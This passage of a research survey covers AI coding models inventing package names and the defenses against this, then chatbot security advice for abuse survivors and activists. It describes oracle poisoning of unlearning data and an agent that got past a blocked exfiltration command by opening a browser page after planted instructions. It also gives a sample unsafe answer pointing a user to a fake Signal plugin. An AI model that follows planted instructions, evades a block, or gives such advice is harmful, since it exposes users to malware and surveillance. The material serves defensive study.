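| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best at reducing bad package names, but it made DeepSeek much worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger drop for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%, and found that the fine-tuned models often ignored formatting instructions.

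The small gain from self-checking is surprising, because most models in the original study could detect their own inventions. CodeLlama tended to label every package valid, so its rate of invented names barely changed. DeepSeek was good at detecting inventions, but its rate fell by only a fifth, probably because it sometimes invented another name when told to avoid the first.

Djire and colleagues tried retrieval and self-checking on eight small models and four programming languages. Retrieval lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but it made seven of the eight models worse on JavaScript, where the smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the cause was their index of npm packages or the way they searched it. Retrieval can do harm if the reference material is poor, so a developer has to test it for each language.

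Self-checking gave Llama 3.1 8B its lowest rate in all four languages, but it raised the Python rate of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 26.4%. On average, it did no better than making the models always choose the most probable token, which requires no extra answers. Both methods brought the average rate down to 25.6%.

More complex methods of choosing tokens were less reliable. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers, pushed the smallest DeepSeek model's rate above 83% in every language. Some of these methods also introduced syntax errors into previously valid code.

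### Restricting the model to a list of packages

Liu and colleagues prevent the model from writing a package name after `pip install` unless the name is on a list of PyPI's packages. When their software detects an install command, it checks every possible next token against the list. If the model has written the letters *s* so far, it can add the token *t* only if some listed name begins with *st*. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and lets the name end only when it matches a complete entry.

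In tests on five small open models, the software eliminated unlisted names and added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to the average answer. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, which is unsurprising because those problems rarely call for an install command and the software seldom intervened.

The guarantee is only that a name is on the list. Suppose a task calls for PyTorch Geometric and the model has already written "pytorch-". If the list lacks pytorch-geometric, the model might end up with pytorch-lightning, a real package with a different purpose. An up-to-date list does contain pytorch-geometric, because somebody registered that name to display a warning. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the packages suited the task.

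The software also doesn't cover packages listed in a project's configuration files. It needs direct access to the model's token probabilities, so someone using a commercial chatbot can't install it. A company that runs its own model could install it and restrict the list to packages its staff have approved.

### Adaptive unlearning and oracle poisoning

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) use a method they call adaptive unlearning to try to stop a model from inventing packages without harming its other abilities. The model answers programming questions, and software checks every package it names against a saved copy of PyPI's list. Further training then makes the listed names more likely and the unlisted ones less likely, while keeping the surrounding text close to what the model would have written before.

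Training minimizes this sum:

1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other text)

For valid names and other text, L is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gives the text a higher probability. For an invented name, L is log(1 + r^β), where r is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant that controls the strength of the suppression. At the start, r is 1 and L is about 0.69. As the name becomes less likely, L approaches zero and training suppresses the name less strongly. Simpler methods keep lowering the name's probability after the model has stopped producing it, which can damage the rest of the model.

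When a question no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and training continues with the new version. This prevents the model from memorizing the safe answer to one wording. In a separate test, the rate of invented names was 10.7% without rewording, 3.9% with six rewordings per question, and 6.3% with ten.

In the main experiment, the rate for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, while its average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13% and the coding score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. This is a much better trade-off than the earlier fine-tuning achieved, although the two studies used different models and tests.

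However, the experiment was small. The training used 20 tasks, chosen because they produced many inventions, and the test questions were two rewordings of each. The result shows that the improvement holds when the wording changes, but not that it extends to new tasks.

The change also affected output unrelated to packages. The 7-billion-parameter model's KL divergence, a measure of how far its output had shifted, was 0.08 on code, 1.42 on questions about packages and 0.99 on general instructions. The four coding tests wouldn't reveal any damage to its responses to general instructions.

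If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves PyPI's list, training will reinforce that name. The researchers call this oracle poisoning, because "oracle" is their term for the source of the labels, here PyPI's list. The developer would get no warning, because the measured rate of invented names would still fall. A single registered name could then reach everyone who uses the retrained model.

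Well-meant registrations cause the same error. The oracle would label pytorch-geometric valid, for example, although the package contains only a warning.

The researchers recommend auditing the saved list for such names. Churilov's registration figure of about 1% suggests there would be few to find. The developer would have to inspect only the PyPI packages that the model names during training, starting with the newest. A much older list would avoid recent squats without an audit, but training would then suppress every legitimate package published since.

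### Signs of a fake at install time

Once a name exists in the registry, a developer has to judge the package behind it. The registry shows when the package was first published, how many versions it has, and often who the author is and where the source code is.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) turns these signs into probabilities. It assigns a 40% probability of trouble to a package that is less than 180 days old and has only one version. A recent package with no named author gets 30%, and one with almost no description gets 25%. If several signs apply, the software uses the highest figure, because the signs overlap too much for their probabilities to be multiplied.

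The paper labels these figures as engineering judgment, and the software revises them as people review its warnings. The 30%, for example, is treated as ten imaginary cases, three of them bad. If reviewers cleared the next 20 packages with that sign, the probability would fall to 3 ÷ (10 + 20), or 10%. A company can set separate thresholds for its response. With the paper's suggested values, the software would block anything above 90%, which includes names missing from PyPI, and send anything else above 20% to a person.

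Hillah and colleagues tested the system on 1,734 programs written by six models. The signs produced ten warnings that a plain lookup would have missed, all about two packages on PyPI. A public database of known malware listed neither package, and the researchers didn't establish that either was malicious. Both may be honest new projects. The test shows that the signs can flag packages that pass a lookup, but it doesn't show that they catch attackers.

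The two-layer detector in *Names Can Hurt* also combines a lookup with a judgment about the package. Its classifier scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of bad names caught, where 1 is perfect. But each test contained only 2 to 12 bad names. For two of the seven models, the score is uninformative because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

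Raj and Sahu found that a simple rule, which flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link, did just as well. A stricter version that accepted only packages with both averaged an F1 of only about 0.55. PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to a project's administrators, so software that uses it must rely mostly on the GitHub link and may flag small legitimate packages that lack one. An attacker could also add a GitHub link in minutes, and Raj and Sahu didn't test the detector against anyone trying to fool it.

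In the trial, when the detector flagged a package name, the software asked for another answer and then turned to a larger model. By the end, 76% of the 300 requests had code without a flagged name, and the user would have received a warning on the rest. Nobody inspected the existing packages that the detector flagged, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Download counts are weaker evidence than a package's age. Anyone who trusted packages with many downloads would have accepted Lanyado's empty one. A link from the project's own documentation is better evidence, because an attacker who registers a name on PyPI can't edit the documentation.

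#### Waiting periods

A company can refuse any package published in the last few days, and some package managers have a setting for this. The delay gives registries and security firms time to find malware. It would work best against packages that researchers notice quickly, as they did with the flood of more than 700 in August 2026.

A waiting period for new releases works less well against slopsquatting than against hijacked updates, because a slopsquatting attacker already expects to wait for victims. Lanyado's package would still have been available after a delay of two weeks, or even two months. If the rule covers new versions of familiar packages, it also delays urgent security fixes. Applying it only to packages that a project has never used avoids that delay but removes the protection against hijacked updates.

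#### Lists of approved packages

An allowlist blocks every package until someone approves it. It stops invented names, squatted names and unrelated packages such as tabula, as long as the reviewer notices that the package is the wrong one. But every new package needs a review, and developers may look for ways around a slow process.

An allowlist has to include each approved package's dependencies. In the PromptMink campaign, all the malware was in the dependencies, so reviewing only the main package would have missed it.

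### What registries can block

A registry can protect all its users, including those who have never heard of slopsquatting. PyPI keeps a list of names that no one can register. It also ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, so an attacker can't register a name that differs from an existing one only in these ways. Even with these rules, outsiders could still register 41 of the names that Churilov reported.

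After removing malware, npm can put a harmless placeholder under the same name so that nobody else can take it. This matters because models may keep suggesting the name long after the malware is gone. Packages that disappeared for other reasons may lack this protection. The models in Churilov's study suggested 15 npm names whose packages were no longer published, and two of those had malware records.

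Prohibiting a name is better than registering a harmless package under it. If the name is prohibited, the install command still fails and the user learns of the mistake. The name also stays off the registry's list, so adaptive unlearning would correctly label it as invented. A placeholder package makes the installation succeed, as Xihe discovered.

Registries can block a name only if they learn about it. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. The npm support site directed such reports to a bug bounty program, which wasn't designed for a list of unregistered names.

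### Why defensive registration can't scale

In the 2024 study alone, models invented 76,489 distinct names for Python packages. Registering them all would enlarge PyPI by about 9%, and most of the effort would be wasted, because the great majority came from a single model. New models would soon add more, and even two models from the same company can have few invented names in common. Defenders would have to keep up with every model, because an attacker needs only one name they have missed.

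Registries could remove a good part of the risk with little work by blocking those of Churilov's 104 shared names that outsiders can register. Their own logs of failed requests would be an even better guide to the most frequent invented names. Beyond those, each additional name blocked would protect fewer people, and some of the blocked names would have suited legitimate projects.

Registries can also reserve names at scale where the errors follow a rule. On ClawHub, assistants often derived a skill's short name from its display name, so Spira and colleagues could work out likely wrong names before querying any model. The marketplace could reserve one or two such names automatically whenever somebody publishes a skill. PyPI could reserve a new package's import name, though it would need a rule for packages that share an import name.

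Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same project name. That would stop an attacker from publishing a copy under an invented owner, but it would break forks, which usually keep the original name. Redirecting the wrong addresses that models are most likely to invent to the genuine project would be less disruptive, but somebody would have to predict those addresses first.

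### Safeguards for agents

#### Searching before fetching

An agent that searches for a project before downloading it has less need to guess its address. Spira and colleagues found that searching greatly reduced the number of wrong repositories. They propose that developers either add examples of correct behavior to the agent's instructions or change the download tool so that it won't run until the agent has searched. Changing the tool is more dependable, because the model might not follow the examples.

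The agent also needs to find the official source, which a search engine may not rank first. ClawHub's search uses the publisher's description of a skill, so an attacker can write a description that matches what users are likely to ask for. In two of ten attempts to install a popular skill, OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 instead chose a similarly named skill that already existed. A rule that only required the skill to exist would have allowed both installations.

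A safer agent would start from the project's own website or documentation and follow its link to the package or repository. This takes longer and exposes the agent to more text from strangers, some of which may contain hostile instructions.

#### Asking for approval

A request for approval helps only if the person can recognize the right name. Spira and colleagues also doubt that people will keep checking as agents become more independent. That is a fair objection to asking for approval before every command, because most users will soon approve without reading.

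An agent could ask for permission much less often if it asked only before adding a new package and reinstalled those already recorded in the project without asking. The request could show the page where the agent found the package's name. This won't help if the first person to approve the package chose the wrong one, because the agent will later reinstall it without asking.

#### Isolating the installation

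Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. The agent installs and tests new packages in a separate environment, such as a disposable virtual machine, that contains no passwords, access tokens or private files and can reach only the sites it needs. Malware that runs during installation then has little to steal. A company can also block installation scripts, but some legitimate packages need them, and malware can still run later, when the program uses the package.

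Partial isolation is easy to overestimate. In one of Spira and colleagues' experiments, the assistant ZeroClaw blocked a command that the planted instructions used to send out the user's conversation, but then sent the conversation by opening a web page in the user's browser. Restricting network access for the whole environment would have been safer than blocking one command.

Isolation also ends when the code goes into real use. The trading program that acquired a PromptMink package needed access to cryptocurrency accounts to work, so a clean test in a virtual machine would have protected the accounts only until the owner began using the program.

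### How the defenses compare

| Defense | What it catches | What it misses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Names that nobody has registered | Squatted names and unrelated real packages | Developer or toolmaker |
| Retrieval | Some inventions, if the reference material is good | Names the model invents despite the added information | Maker of the assistant |
| Self-checking | Inventions the model recognizes | Inventions it believes, and new ones in the second answer | Maker of the assistant |
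| Fine-tuning and adaptive unlearning | Most inventions in the tests so far | Squatted names that the training data labels as valid | Model developer |
| Restricting the model to a list | Every unlisted name in the commands it covers | Squatted names on the list, and real packages that don't suit the task | Whoever runs the model |
| Package age, author and history | New packages with sparse records | Older fakes and fakes with convincing records | Developer or company |
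| Waiting period | Malware that others find quickly | Fakes that stay unnoticed for longer than the delay | Developer or company |
| Allowlist | Everything that nobody has approved | Mistaken approvals and malicious updates | Company |
| Prohibited names and placeholders | Chosen names, for every user of the registry | Every other name | Registry |
| Defensive registration | Chosen names, at the price of hiding the user's mistake | Every other name | Project owner or volunteer |
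| Searching before fetching | Guessed names and owners | Fakes that rank well in search results | Maker of the agent |
| Human approval | Names the person recognizes as wrong | Plausible names the person can't judge | Maker of the agent and user |
| Isolation | Theft from the machine during installation and testing | Harm once the code is in real use | Company or user |

No study has tested these defenses together, but some clearly cover gaps in others. A lookup finds names that don't exist, and a package's age and author can expose a recently registered fake. An allowlist excludes both, as well as older fakes, provided somebody maintains it.

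A programmer working alone usually has no allowlist and can't retrain the model or change the registry's rules. The most useful remaining check is to compare the chatbot's install command, character by character, with the one on the project's own website. This takes about a minute and catches both squatted names and unrelated packages. It doesn't work if the model invented the whole project, but in that case the programmer will find either no official website or one as new as the package.

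## How chatbots answer people at risk, and what a safer answer contains

A programmer can check an install command against the project's website in about a minute, but someone who asks a chatbot how to remove an abusive partner's access to her phone has no single page to check the answer against. Even if every product in the answer exists, the advice can be useless or alert her partner.

### Questions from abuse survivors

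Prakash and colleagues collected 193 questions about technology and partner abuse from Reddit, Quora and earlier research. In 54 of them, the person asking could have been the abuser, such as someone looking for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. The main results cover the other 139.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, which are built on Claude and GPT models. They graded GPT-4o on all 139 questions and the others on 43 each, for 268 answers in total. They compared each answer with about three trusted sources, such as guides from survivor support organizations, and rated its accuracy, completeness and safety.

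The study's prompt helped GPT-4o and Claude by telling them to act as advocates for abuse victims and put safety first. In early trials with simpler prompts, the models' answers often didn't address safety well enough. A survivor who types only her question may therefore get a worse answer than the ones in the study.

The paper gives two overall failure rates without explaining the difference. In the introduction, 81% of the answers are ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. In the results, 86% are imperfect, a category that also includes unsafe answers. The extra 5%, about 13 answers, were most likely accurate and complete but lacked a safety warning. Both rates count an answer as a failure if it missed a single tip, so the share of answers that left out a critical safety warning, 60%, is a better measure of the danger.

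The accuracy ratings are less certain than those for completeness and safety. Before dividing the work, two graders independently rated the same 30 answers and agreed that all were completely accurate. In the final results, the share of answers rated less than completely accurate ranged from 44% to 62%, depending on the model. At those rates, 30 randomly chosen answers would almost never all be completely accurate, so the graders either started with unusually good answers or became stricter later. Their agreement on completeness and safety was substantial.

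| Error | Cases | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment | 21 | A VPN hides traffic but stops none of these |
| Recommending a more secure Wi-Fi network against spyware or an abuser in the same home | 19 | The abuser may share the network or already have access to the phone |
| Recommending new passwords against online harassment | 16 | A harasser doesn't need the victim's password |
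| Recommending radio detectors for hidden devices | 11 | They are largely ineffective |
| Describing static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups as signs of spyware | 10 | They aren't reliable signs |
| Not warning her to avoid tipping off the abuser while she collects evidence | 88 | The abuser may destroy the evidence |
| Not warning that changes could make the abuse worse | 80 | An abuser who loses access may become violent |
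| Not explaining how to use a backup safely | 33 | Restoring apps can reinstall the spyware |

All four models made the VPN error, but they left out each of the two warnings about four times as often. The chatbots made for survivors did no better overall. Experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share, and 54% of GPT-4o's, the lowest.

Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate how confident they would be in following the answers and how difficult that would be. On average, survivors were most confident in Aimee's answers, although the experts had found those unsafe most often. Survivors rated answers similarly whether or not the experts considered them perfect, but only 22 of the answers they saw were perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

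The survivors noticed dangers that the models left out. In 72 comments, they worried that following the advice would provoke the abuser. One wrote that getting her own phone plan could start an argument because her spouse pays the bills. A warning might have helped someone who hadn't thought of that risk.

The models in this study are now old, and the researchers didn't use reasoning modes. Partner abuse also differs from state surveillance. An abusive partner may know the passcode and handle the phone every day. A government is more likely to work from a distance, by monitoring the network, pressuring companies or sending spyware.

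Good advice for a journalist or activist can be bad advice for someone whose partner is the threat. Signal protects messages from someone who monitors the network, but it does little against a partner who can unlock the phone and read them. A VPN can help someone whose government blocks websites, but not someone whose partner has put spyware on her phone. The study's percentages don't apply to journalists or activists, but chatbots probably also give them technical steps without considering how the adversary will react.

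### Newer models and the missing warning

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 450 reworded Reddit questions about privacy, safety and security. Experts wrote a checklist for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to score the answers. The average score was 82%, and GPT-5 scored highest at 87%.

These scores are easier to earn than they look, because an answer gets points for every false or harmful statement it avoids. One question is why a Tor bridge, a hidden entry point to the Tor network, conceals that someone is using Tor. The factual part of its checklist is worth 21 points, 8 of them for avoiding two false claims, so an empty answer would score 38% on that part.

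The researchers treated answers that scored below 65% as low quality, and 14% of all answers fell into that group. That is about one in seven, though they describe it as roughly one in ten. The share ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3.

The most serious failures involved people at risk. When somebody asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that removing it suddenly could provoke violence. Prakash and colleagues found the same omission in the older models. Another model advised someone hiding from an abuser to visit a store in disguise, on the grounds that abusers rarely shop at midday. Meiklejohn and colleagues don't report how often models left out the warning about violence, so the omission may be rarer than it was in the older models.

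The test excludes questions whose answers depend on a particular version of an app or phone, so it doesn't measure how often models invent menu options. It is also entirely in English.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, answers to ordinary users' questions received the higher scores. Even among these, two highly rated answers from Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted each other about HTTPS, the encryption that websites use. According to one, HTTPS also confirms that the browser has reached the right domain. According to the other, it guarantees only encryption. A user who received only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect a contradiction.

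Nobody seems to have published a similar test based on questions from journalists or activists under surveillance. In the closest study, by the media and journalism research center MJRC (2026), experts assessed free chatbots' answers about human rights, media freedom and political participation in 15 countries. Quality varied considerably between countries and languages. The study didn't cover security advice, but this variation is a reason for caution in applying English results to someone who asks in Farsi or Uyghur.

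### How professionals choose a tool

People who advise at-risk users professionally usually ask questions before they recommend a tool. For *How Experts Personalize Privacy & Security Advice for At-Risk Users* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues interviewed 18 such advisers in 2023, most of whom worked with human rights defenders, journalists or targets of partner abuse. The advisers try to find out who is threatening the client, what she can afford and operate, and what she is willing to change.

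One adviser admitted to recommending the wrong protection for a client's web browsing after failing to ask whether the client wanted to hide his IP address from websites, stop others from intercepting his traffic or just keep the connection fast. These goals call for different tools, so a chatbot that replies "use a VPN" without asking about the user's goal makes the same mistake.

A tool can also put its user in danger. Some advisers don't recommend VPNs where few people use them, because a VPN could attract attention. One adviser works where giving such advice is illegal and tries to check whether new clients are secretly with the government. In some regions, even carrying a second phone looks suspicious. Deleting sensitive messages is common advice, but the authorities may inspect the phone and notice that messages are missing.

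Advisers sometimes choose weaker protection because the client can manage it. One adviser considers suggesting that a freelance journalist who can't pay for a password manager keep a written list in a safe place at home, or even reuse passwords. Another adviser recommended a security key, a small device that confirms a login, to a client whose email had been hacked. The adviser showed the client how it worked and gave examples of people it had protected, but the client didn't use one and was hacked again.

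A chatbot can ask some of the same questions, but it has few ways to check the answers. Clients exaggerate their technical skills, play down threats they have grown used to, or attribute ordinary faults to an attacker. Advisers check by inspecting devices, asking colleagues or watching people work. One adviser learned that an organization's staff were using pirated antivirus programs only by visiting the organization.

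Guo and colleagues also asked advisers about self-service tools that use a questionnaire to tailor advice. Several thought these tools were too risky for people in serious danger, partly because the advice goes out of date. One recalled that LastPass went from being the most widely recommended password manager to being known as the worst within five years, after a series of breaches.

The researchers propose that such tools give examples of when their advice could do harm, warn users when the advice is old, and direct people in distress to a human. All three proposals would also suit today's chatbots, though the researchers weren't writing about them.

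Access Now's helpline for activists and journalists is even more cautious. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, told Kriesel in *Digital security for dangerous times* that his team gives no general advice. He compared giving it to prescribing medicine without a blood test. The team can take six or seven months to assess a client's risks and needs. A chatbot has only seconds to respond, so it can't do the same, but it can ask one question when the answer would change its advice.

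### Refer, recommend or search

An assistant could refer a person at risk to a guide or helpline without naming a tool, name a tool and explain how to verify it, or search the web before answering. No study seems to have compared these approaches.

When a mistake could be dangerous, a chatbot can refer the user to a trained person who takes charge. Access Now's helpline is free for activists, journalists and other members of civil society, operates around the clock in ten languages and responds within two hours, according to its page *Digital Security Helpline*. The page also lists guides from other organizations, including EFF's Surveillance Self-Defense. A chatbot that makes a referral without naming a tool can't invent one, but it could still invent the helpline's address. Its developer can prevent that by storing the address instead of letting the model generate it.

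Someone referred to a security guide or a helpline may not get help. A government that blocks a messenger can also block a guide. Access Now's helpline has to verify who is asking before it can help, and its ten languages include Arabic and Russian but not Farsi, Tibetan or Uyghur. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that the helpline once received 50,000 requests during protests and an internet shutdown in one country. It has 25 staff. At least six other help desks have disappeared since the United States cut its funding. If the assistant won't name any tool, someone who can't reach a helpline will probably search for a tool herself and may find a fake.

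A chatbot that names a tool and explains how to verify it gives a person at risk something they can use immediately. The check may also protect them if the chatbot is wrong. This approach works best for a few well-known products, such as Signal, whose makers publish clear instructions.

Every check and warning makes the answer longer, and people may stop reading. In the survey of survivors, 71 comments described answers as overwhelming. Of these, 41 were about the chatbot Ruth, which starts each answer with a standard introduction. One of Ruth's answers was 692 words long. A model can also invent the details people would use to check its advice, such as a web address or a code for verifying a file.

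In interviews for *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, people who support survivors asked for safety warnings, citations and a sign that an expert had checked the answer. One suggested warning that a change might alert the abuser. People are more likely to read such a warning next to the step it concerns than a general disclaimer at the top, though the researchers haven't tested this.

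Of these policies, only a live search can catch changes from the past week. It can show that an app is no longer in a country's store or that a security company has just exposed a fake, both of which a model working from memory would miss.

A search can also lead the assistant to the fake, as happened with Perplexity and the Wells Fargo page. Another risk is prompt injection through web pages, which remains unsolved according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think*.

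One solution is for a chatbot to search only documents that experts have approved. JESS, a safety chatbot for journalists in the United States, does this and links to its sources. Most of its documents came from Mike Christie, a former head of safety at Reuters, according to *Safety First* by JESS co-creator Gina Chua. Restricting the search should keep out fake download pages, but Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity* notes that models still make mistakes when they retrieve information from reliable sources. It recommends letting users see which sources an answer used.

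The documents also need regular updates. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, who tested JESS, said some important security material was out of date, according to CJR's *Your Job Is (More) Safe with JESS* (2026). The team has since updated that material. Shelton found the chatbot helpful but thinks some situations still call for a person.

The three policies work better together. For an ordinary question about a well-known tool, the assistant can name the tool, use a stored link and search the maker's site for recent changes. If the person may already have spyware or be in physical danger, it should first refer her to a helpline, then give one or two safe steps she can take while she waits, because the helpline may not answer.

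### A messenger that has left the app store

Suppose a woman writes that Signal has disappeared from the app store in her country. She is afraid that the government is reading her messages, and she asks which encryption plugin to install. A harmful answer might read:

An unsafe answer tells someone without the app store version of Signal that they need a separate plugin to encrypt their messages. It tells them to search the web for one, download the Android file, allow installation from unknown sources, and give the plugin access to their contacts, texts and files so that it can protect them. It also claims that adding a VPN will make their conversations completely secure. Signal encrypts messages by default and has no encryption plugin, so a file offered as one may be spyware, and a VPN would not stop it from reading data on the phone. A safer answer says this and directs the person to Signal's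 official website or app store listing.

The answer contains no invented product name, but it could easily lead her to a fake like ProSpy's plugin. A better one might read:

> Don't install an encryption plugin. Signal has no such plugin and already encrypts every message. An app that claims to add encryption to Signal is a fake. If Signal is still on your phone, don't delete it. To install or update it on Android, use Signal's official download page, linked here. If your phone refuses the update, or a second Signal icon appears, stop and don't open the new app. On an iPhone, don't install Signal from a website. I don't know whether Signal is legal or blocked where you live. If someone might search your phone, ask a local group you trust whether having the app could put you at risk. If you have already installed a plugin, turn the phone off if that's safe. Use a different device to contact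 Access Now's helpline, linked here, and to change your important passwords. Don't delete the plugin until you have asked the helpline, because an expert may need to examine it.

The better answer first corrects the false premise. If it began with the download page, she might install the genuine Signal and then keep looking for a plugin. A model that isn't sure whether a plugin exists should check the maker's website. If it finds nothing there, it should tell her so and advise her not to install one.

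A harmful answer sends a person at risk to a web search, where they have to tell the tool's official page from its imitations. A better answer gives them a link that the assistant's developer has stored and checked. If that page is blocked, the assistant could suggest asking a helpline for a genuine copy, but it shouldn't offer the next site in the search results.

The advice about a refused update or a second icon lets her check who made the file without special software. It won't help if she has never had Signal on the phone, so the assistant would need to offer another check.

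The better answer is also specific about what the model doesn't know. Its warning that Signal might be illegal gives her a question to ask before she installs it, whereas a general statement that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help her decide anything. The harmful answer suggests a VPN she didn't ask for, which might attract attention, and ends by promising complete security.

In the better answer, the chatbot doesn't ask her name, what work she does or who she writes to. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* warns that an opponent in a legal dispute could request a whistleblower's chat logs. The risk is different for someone who fears her government, but she too should tell the chatbot only what is needed to answer her question.

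The last paragraph of the better answer is there because people often ask for advice after trying something. Turning the phone off stops the plugin from sending more data, and changing her passwords on another device keeps the new ones from the plugin. If she only tried to find and delete the plugin, she might miss it, because ProSpy changed its name and icon after installation.

She might also destroy evidence. A forensic examination, which Amnesty International (2024) recommends when there are strong signs of an attack, may show what the plugin took and who else she needs to warn. Amnesty's *Support against digital attacks* (2024) lists a helpline for members of civil society who suspect spyware.

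Restarting the phone wouldn't remove a plugin that she installed herself. Al-Maskati recommends restarting at least twice a day because some government spyware exists only in the phone's temporary memory, which a restart clears. A factory reset normally removes the plugin, but restoring her apps from a backup could bring it back.

This paragraph would need to change if she feared her partner instead of the government, because a partner who lives with her might notice that the phone was off and become violent. The assistant should then suggest that she contact a domestic violence service from a device her partner can't access before she changes anything on the phone.

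### Checks that don't require technical skills

The easiest check is to look for the product on the website of the company that supposedly makes it. If Signal's website doesn't mention a plugin, that is good evidence it isn't genuine. This works for add-ons, updates and "Pro" versions of known apps, but not for an unfamiliar VPN.

Following the link from the maker's website to an official app store is safer than searching the store, because search results can include lookalike apps. Checking the developer's name in the listing can help, but an impostor can choose a name that differs from the real one by a word or a letter.

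Developers sign their Android apps with a secret digital key, and Android automatically blocks an update signed with a different key from the installed app. Someone who already has the genuine Signal can therefore have Android check a new file by installing it over the existing app. If Android blocks the installation, the file may be a fake. She should not delete the old app to make the new one install, because that would remove the genuine signature that Android uses for the comparison.

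A fake can avoid this check by identifying itself to Android as a different app, but it will then appear as a second icon beside the original. Android normally doesn't let a newly installed app run until someone opens it, so she can still delete the fake before it runs.

If there is no earlier copy on the phone, she can compare the file's signing fingerprint, a long code that identifies the developer's key, with the one the maker publishes. This usually requires a computer and some experience, so many people will need help from a friend or a helpline. She should get the published code from somewhere other than the page that supplied the file, because a fake page can display the fingerprint of its own fake file, and the two codes will match.

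A person at risk who receives a link from a colleague should call the colleague on a number she already has instead of replying. A reply to the email that targeted the World Uyghur Congress might have gone to the attacker. A phone call takes a minute and requires no knowledge of software.

Access Now's team asks who developed a tool, where it is based, what information it collects and how it stores it. If the team can't get answers, it prefers a less advanced tool that protects the data. Anyone can apply the same rule to an unfamiliar app. But complete answers don't prove that an app is safe, as the fake company behind Earth VPN showed.
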